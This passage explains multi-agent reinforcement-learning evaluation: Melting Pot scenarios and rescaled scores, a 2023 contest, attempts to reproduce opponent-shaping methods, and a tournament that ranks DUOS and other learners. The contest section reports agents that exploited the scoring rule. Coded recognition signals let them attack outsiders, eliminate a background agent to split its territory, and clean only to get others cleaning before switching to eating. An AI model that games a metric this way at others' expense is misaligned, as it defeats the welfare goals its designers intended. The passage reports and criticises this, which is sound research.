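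The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in others, where they have to adapt to how the background population behaves. In Clean Up, for example, they may join a group that takes turns cleaning, or make up most of a group that includes free-riders. Some background agents clean only when others do. To make these agents, the designers trained a network to carry out separate behaviours on command and wrote a short script to switch between them.

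The evaluators draw each focal agent independently, so a group can't rely on a fixed division of labour. If three of seven agents have learned only to clean and four only to harvest, the group they draw may contain no cleaners. Another scenario fills every place with the same policy, which exposes agents that do well only because others do a different job.

The Melting Pot suite began with 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded it to more than 50 worlds and more than 250 scenarios.

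### How agents trained on a shared reward fared

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, once with each agent keeping its own reward and once with all agents sharing the group's reward. The shared-reward agents did worse on average in the test scenarios. In Melting Pot's versions of Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, two of the three algorithms scored about as well in self-play with either reward. With unfamiliar partners, however, the shared-reward agents scored closer to agents that act at random. Their training partners had all cooperated, so these agents had never needed to protect themselves against a defector.

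Clean Up was the exception. Only agents with a shared reward learned to do significantly better than random in it. The selfish agents never got the river clean, so they couldn't produce any apples, and their protection against free-riders was of little use.

The overall pattern was the same in the later release, but agents with a shared reward now did best in Stag Hunt as well as in the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. Both the scenarios and the training had changed, so either change, or both, may have caused the reversal in Stag Hunt.

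The ranking of the algorithms changed too. In 2021, V-MPO came first and a simpler actor-critic method came last, but in *Melting Pot 2.0* the simpler method came first. The most likely explanation the report offers is that the second release gave the simpler method a component V-MPO already had, which normalises value estimates when rewards vary in size. If so, the 2021 ranking partly measured how well the algorithms handled differences in the size of rewards.

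Melting Pot's rescaled scores can also be misleading. The evaluators set the worst agent's return to 0 and the best agent's to 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually one trained directly on the test scenario. In the suite's Coin Game, none of the tested algorithms had learned to cooperate, but all had high rescaled scores because the random agent did so badly. If the random agent scored −100 and the best agent 10, for example, an agent with 0 points would get a rescaled score of 0.91. A score of 1 can also be below the best possible result, because the agents trained on the test scenarios were selfish and often did poorly in Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

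### What the contest rewarded

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used this protocol in four worlds, including Clean Up and an eight-player relative of "IPD in the Matrix". Teams could study 22 public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final submissions of 23 teams on 51 hidden ones, with 80 episodes per submission. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

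The winning team wrote a separate program for each world instead of training agents, and included rules that let its agents recognise one another. In a world where players claim territory by painting walls, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the painting beam. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the routine as an outsider and attacked it when they could reach it. In Clean Up, they first lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the water became the cleaners. These rules work like the self-play convention in the earlier example, except that the programmers chose them deliberately.

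Other teams tried this too. One trained its agents with reinforcement learning but also gave them hand-coded signals, such as turning an unpopular colour so that teammates would recognise them. The team mixed up two colour codes in one world and did badly there.

Videos of the submissions show behavior that recognition made possible. In one video, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and divided its territory. In a Clean Up scenario where background agents cleaned if another agent did, focal agents started cleaning to get the others to clean, then switched to eating apples.

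The scoring rule encouraged this. Suppose three agents share a territory worth 90 points, so that each gets 30. If two focal agents eliminate the third, they get 45 each, although the group produces no more than before. Their score would still rise if the fight destroyed a quarter of the territory. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but the score measured only whether the focal agents achieved their own goals.

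According to Trivedi and colleagues, teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, and this was worst among the hand-written programs. The top two teams also did very well in some worlds and very badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams within each world, used several measures of welfare and made the hidden scenarios less like the public ones.

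Reporting the background agents' average return would catch much of this. When Leibo and colleagues calculated it for their own agents, background agents usually earned more alongside agents with a shared reward than alongside selfish ones. The main score had therefore ranked the agents that were generally better for their partners below the selfish ones. The background return can't replace the focal return, though, because an agent that lets everyone exploit it would score very well. Adding up all the returns doesn't work across the whole suite either, since the total is always zero in purely competitive games.

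### Three methods to rerun

Before running a tournament between published methods, Lee and colleagues tested whether their copies of the methods could reproduce results from the original papers. Three were opponent-shaping methods that their inventors had reported to be cooperative and hard to exploit.

LOQA assumes that a partner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the return the partner expects from that action. The agent's policy affects those returns. If the agent defects more after the partner defects, the partner's Q for defection falls, and the partner should defect less. Aghajohari and colleagues reported that LOQA agents learn a policy close to tit-for-tat.

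Advantage Alignment simplifies this calculation. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual play. The method by Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, makes the action at step t more or less likely according to

A₁(t) + βγ · [sum of γ^(t−k) · A₁(k) over earlier steps k] · A₂(t),

where A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the agent and its partner, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose cooperating costs the agent 1 and gains the partner 2, and let βγ be 1. If the bracket is +1, because past play has gone well for the agent, the total is −1 + 2 = 1 and cooperation becomes more likely. If it is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3 and cooperation becomes less likely. The paper reports a policy resembling tit-for-tat, averaged over ten seeds.

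Reciprocator, by Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, keeps an account of favours. An agent's influence is the change its action makes to the other's expected return, compared with its usual behaviour. At every step,

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on the agent − agent's influence on the partner,

extra reward = old balance × agent's influence on the partner.

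A Reciprocator agent gets extra reward for helping a partner that has helped it and for retaliating against one that has harmed it. In the original experiments with negative payoffs, Reciprocator averaged between −1.03 and −1.06 per round with every kind of partner, including naive learners and M-FOS. Full cooperation would have given −1.

### What the reruns found

Lee and colleagues wrote down their checks and pass marks in advance, except for one follow-up test. The table shows the main results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

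| Method | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Average of −1.04, against a published −1.06 | Matched |
| M-FOS | −0.48 and −0.47, against a published −0.51 | Passed |
| Reciprocator, published formula | 0 of 8 seeds | Failed |
| Reciprocator, released code | 8 of 8 seeds | Passed |
| Shaper | Average of 2.97, with a pass mark of 3.15 | Failed |
| LOQA, settings in the paper | 1 of 3 seeds | Failed |
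| LOQA, settings in the released code | 0 of 3 seeds | Failed |
| Advantage Alignment, LOLA's payoffs | 0 of 3 seeds | Failed |
| Advantage Alignment, payoffs raised by 1.5 | 0 of 3 seeds | Failed |

The last two rows use the same game with payoffs in different units, which can still affect how an algorithm learns. The researchers tried both because the original paper doesn't report its payoffs.

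Reciprocator's result is the easiest to interpret. The released program reproduces the reported behaviour, but the published formula doesn't, so anyone who built the method from the paper would probably conclude that it doesn't work.

The failure of Advantage Alignment is harder to assess. If the rebuilt method succeeded on half of all seeds, six failures in a row would happen only once in 64 attempts, so bad luck is unlikely. An error in the rebuild is more plausible, since Duque and colleagues released no code for this experiment. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on top of LOQA's code. A problem with that code or with how they ran it could have affected both methods, so the two failures aren't independent.

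The evidence against LOQA is weaker still. A method that works on 70% of seeds would succeed on at most one seed out of three about a fifth of the time. The LOQA paper gives 4,500 training iterations in the text but 7,000 in the caption of the figure that Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce. The stopping point matters because, according to Aghajohari and colleagues, agents become less likely to retaliate once they see almost nothing but cooperation.

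Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the tournament but entered Shaper with a warning, although it also passed with only one of three seeds. Shaper had come fairly close to its pass mark and had passed its checks in another game, but a reader could reasonably object to the different treatment.

They also rebuilt Meulemans and colleagues' COALA-PG, which has no released code. Their copy learned only to shape naive learners and did not reproduce the training with mixed partners that had led to cooperation. The copy's last place in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma therefore isn't good evidence about the original.

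A control pair of naive learners also passed the Coin Game check for Reciprocator, which made the check uninformative under the rules set in advance. Naive learners paired with Reciprocator had an average own-coin rate of 61.7%, and all four seeds passed the 52% threshold, but one of the two control pairs reached 53.1%. Reciprocator may well have had an effect, since 61.7% is clearly above both controls, but two control runs are too few to show how much the rate varies by chance.

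### DUOS with a copy and with a naive learner

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS, the method that learns its own update rule, in the tournament. After each 20-round match, a fixed neural network takes the agent's record of play as input and adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The researchers trained this network over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy.

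Testing DUOS only in self-play would have missed how much its cooperation depends on its partner. At the standard payoffs, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime of 50 matches, and agents from different training runs also cooperated with one another. Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds and its partner in 92.9%. The naive learner averaged a payoff of 0.90 per round, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

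To find out how DUOS achieved this, the researchers played its final policy unchanged from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore led its partner to cooperate by changing its behaviour over time, which a test of the final policy alone would not have shown.

The training partly explains the self-play result. DUOS spent 40% of its training lifetimes with copies of itself, and in those lifetimes each copy received credit for the average of both returns. Averaging the returns is a sensible way to find a rule that works well when everyone uses it, but it is a team reward, so the 93.4% doesn't show that two agents with separate interests would learn to cooperate. M-FOS and Shaper had trained only against naive learners before the tournament, which put them at a disadvantage in self-play. When Lee and colleagues also trained M-FOS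 with copies of itself, it scored slightly higher than DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Rankings that depend on the other entrants

In the tournament, every pair of methods played lifetimes of 50 matches, and both sides could keep learning between matches. An entrant's score was its own average reward over all opponents, not counting self-play. The table gives the ranks of the main entrants, and a dash means a method didn't enter. LOLA and POLA took part in versions that had to infer the partner's policy from its moves.

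| Method | Prisoner's dilemma (9 entrants) | Matching Pennies (7) | Chicken (7) | Stag Hunt (7) | Coin Game (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| LOLA | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Shaper | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| M-FOS | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| POLA | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Reciprocator | 7 | – | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Naive learner | 8 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

No method did well in every game. Reciprocator came first in Chicken and last in Stag Hunt, and M-FOS did the reverse. DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma, although six of its eight opponents earned more than it did in their matches. In Stag Hunt, DUOS earned more than every opponent but came fifth, because a player can only earn more than its partner by hunting the hare, and the other methods more often caught the stag together.

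Cooperation mostly didn't survive the change of partner. Two players who take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma average 2.5 per round. Both players averaged more than that over their lifetimes in only two of the 36 pairings, LOLA with DUOS and LOLA with the naive learner. Reciprocator, which had cooperated with naive learners in its inventors' experiments, earned 1.08 against one here, while the naive learner earned 1.93. Little of the earlier result carried over, but this doesn't contradict it, because the payoffs, the length of training and the way the agents estimated their returns all differed from the original.

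The order of the entrants also depends on who else takes part. Lee and colleagues first ran Chicken without Shaper, and DUOS won with 1.81 while the naive learner came fourth with 1.64. They then added Shaper, which nearly always goes straight. DUOS refused to give way, so the two kept crashing and DUOS earned 0.07. The naive learner swerved and earned 0.98. Averaging over six opponents instead of five gives

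DUOS: (5 × 1.81 + 0.07) / 6 = 1.52,

naive learner: (5 × 1.64 + 0.98) / 6 = 1.53.

The naive learner moved up to second place and DUOS dropped to third, although neither had played differently against the original opponents. Only 0.22 points separated the first and last of the seven entrants, and the winner earned about half of the 3 points that two drivers get when both swerve.

Removing the naive learner from the published prisoner's dilemma results has the same effect. DUOS and LOLA stay first and second, but Reciprocator rises from seventh to about level with Shaper for third. The methods designed to exploit naive learners had gained many of their points against that one opponent.

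Lee and colleagues also rescaled each game's scores and averaged them over all five games. DUOS came first with 0.815 and Shaper second with 0.713. Before Shaper was added to Chicken and Stag Hunt, DUOS had averaged 0.862, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.88. Adding Shaper moved DUOS's average outside that interval, which reflects only the variation between training seeds.

The researchers entered their own method, DUOS, in a tournament whose format, games and opponents they chose, so some caution about its first place is reasonable. DUOS trained on the same 20-round matches used in the tournament, while the rebuilt COALA-PG trained on 10-round matches. Most methods had three to five training seeds. Other choices worked against DUOS. It had access only to its own payoffs and the moves in its matches, whereas M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner received the partner's current policy in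 the payoff-table games. Reciprocator also got 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers also published the results with Shaper, although those results lowered DUOS's rank.

They also trained a version of DUOS on Chicken and entered it in the tournament without Shaper. DUOS's score rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third because it gave way to drivers that go straight, which raised their scores by even more. The researchers then trained a new opponent to exploit each version. The opponent earned 0.89 more per round than tit-for-tat would have against the version trained on Chicken, but only 0.02 more against the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma.
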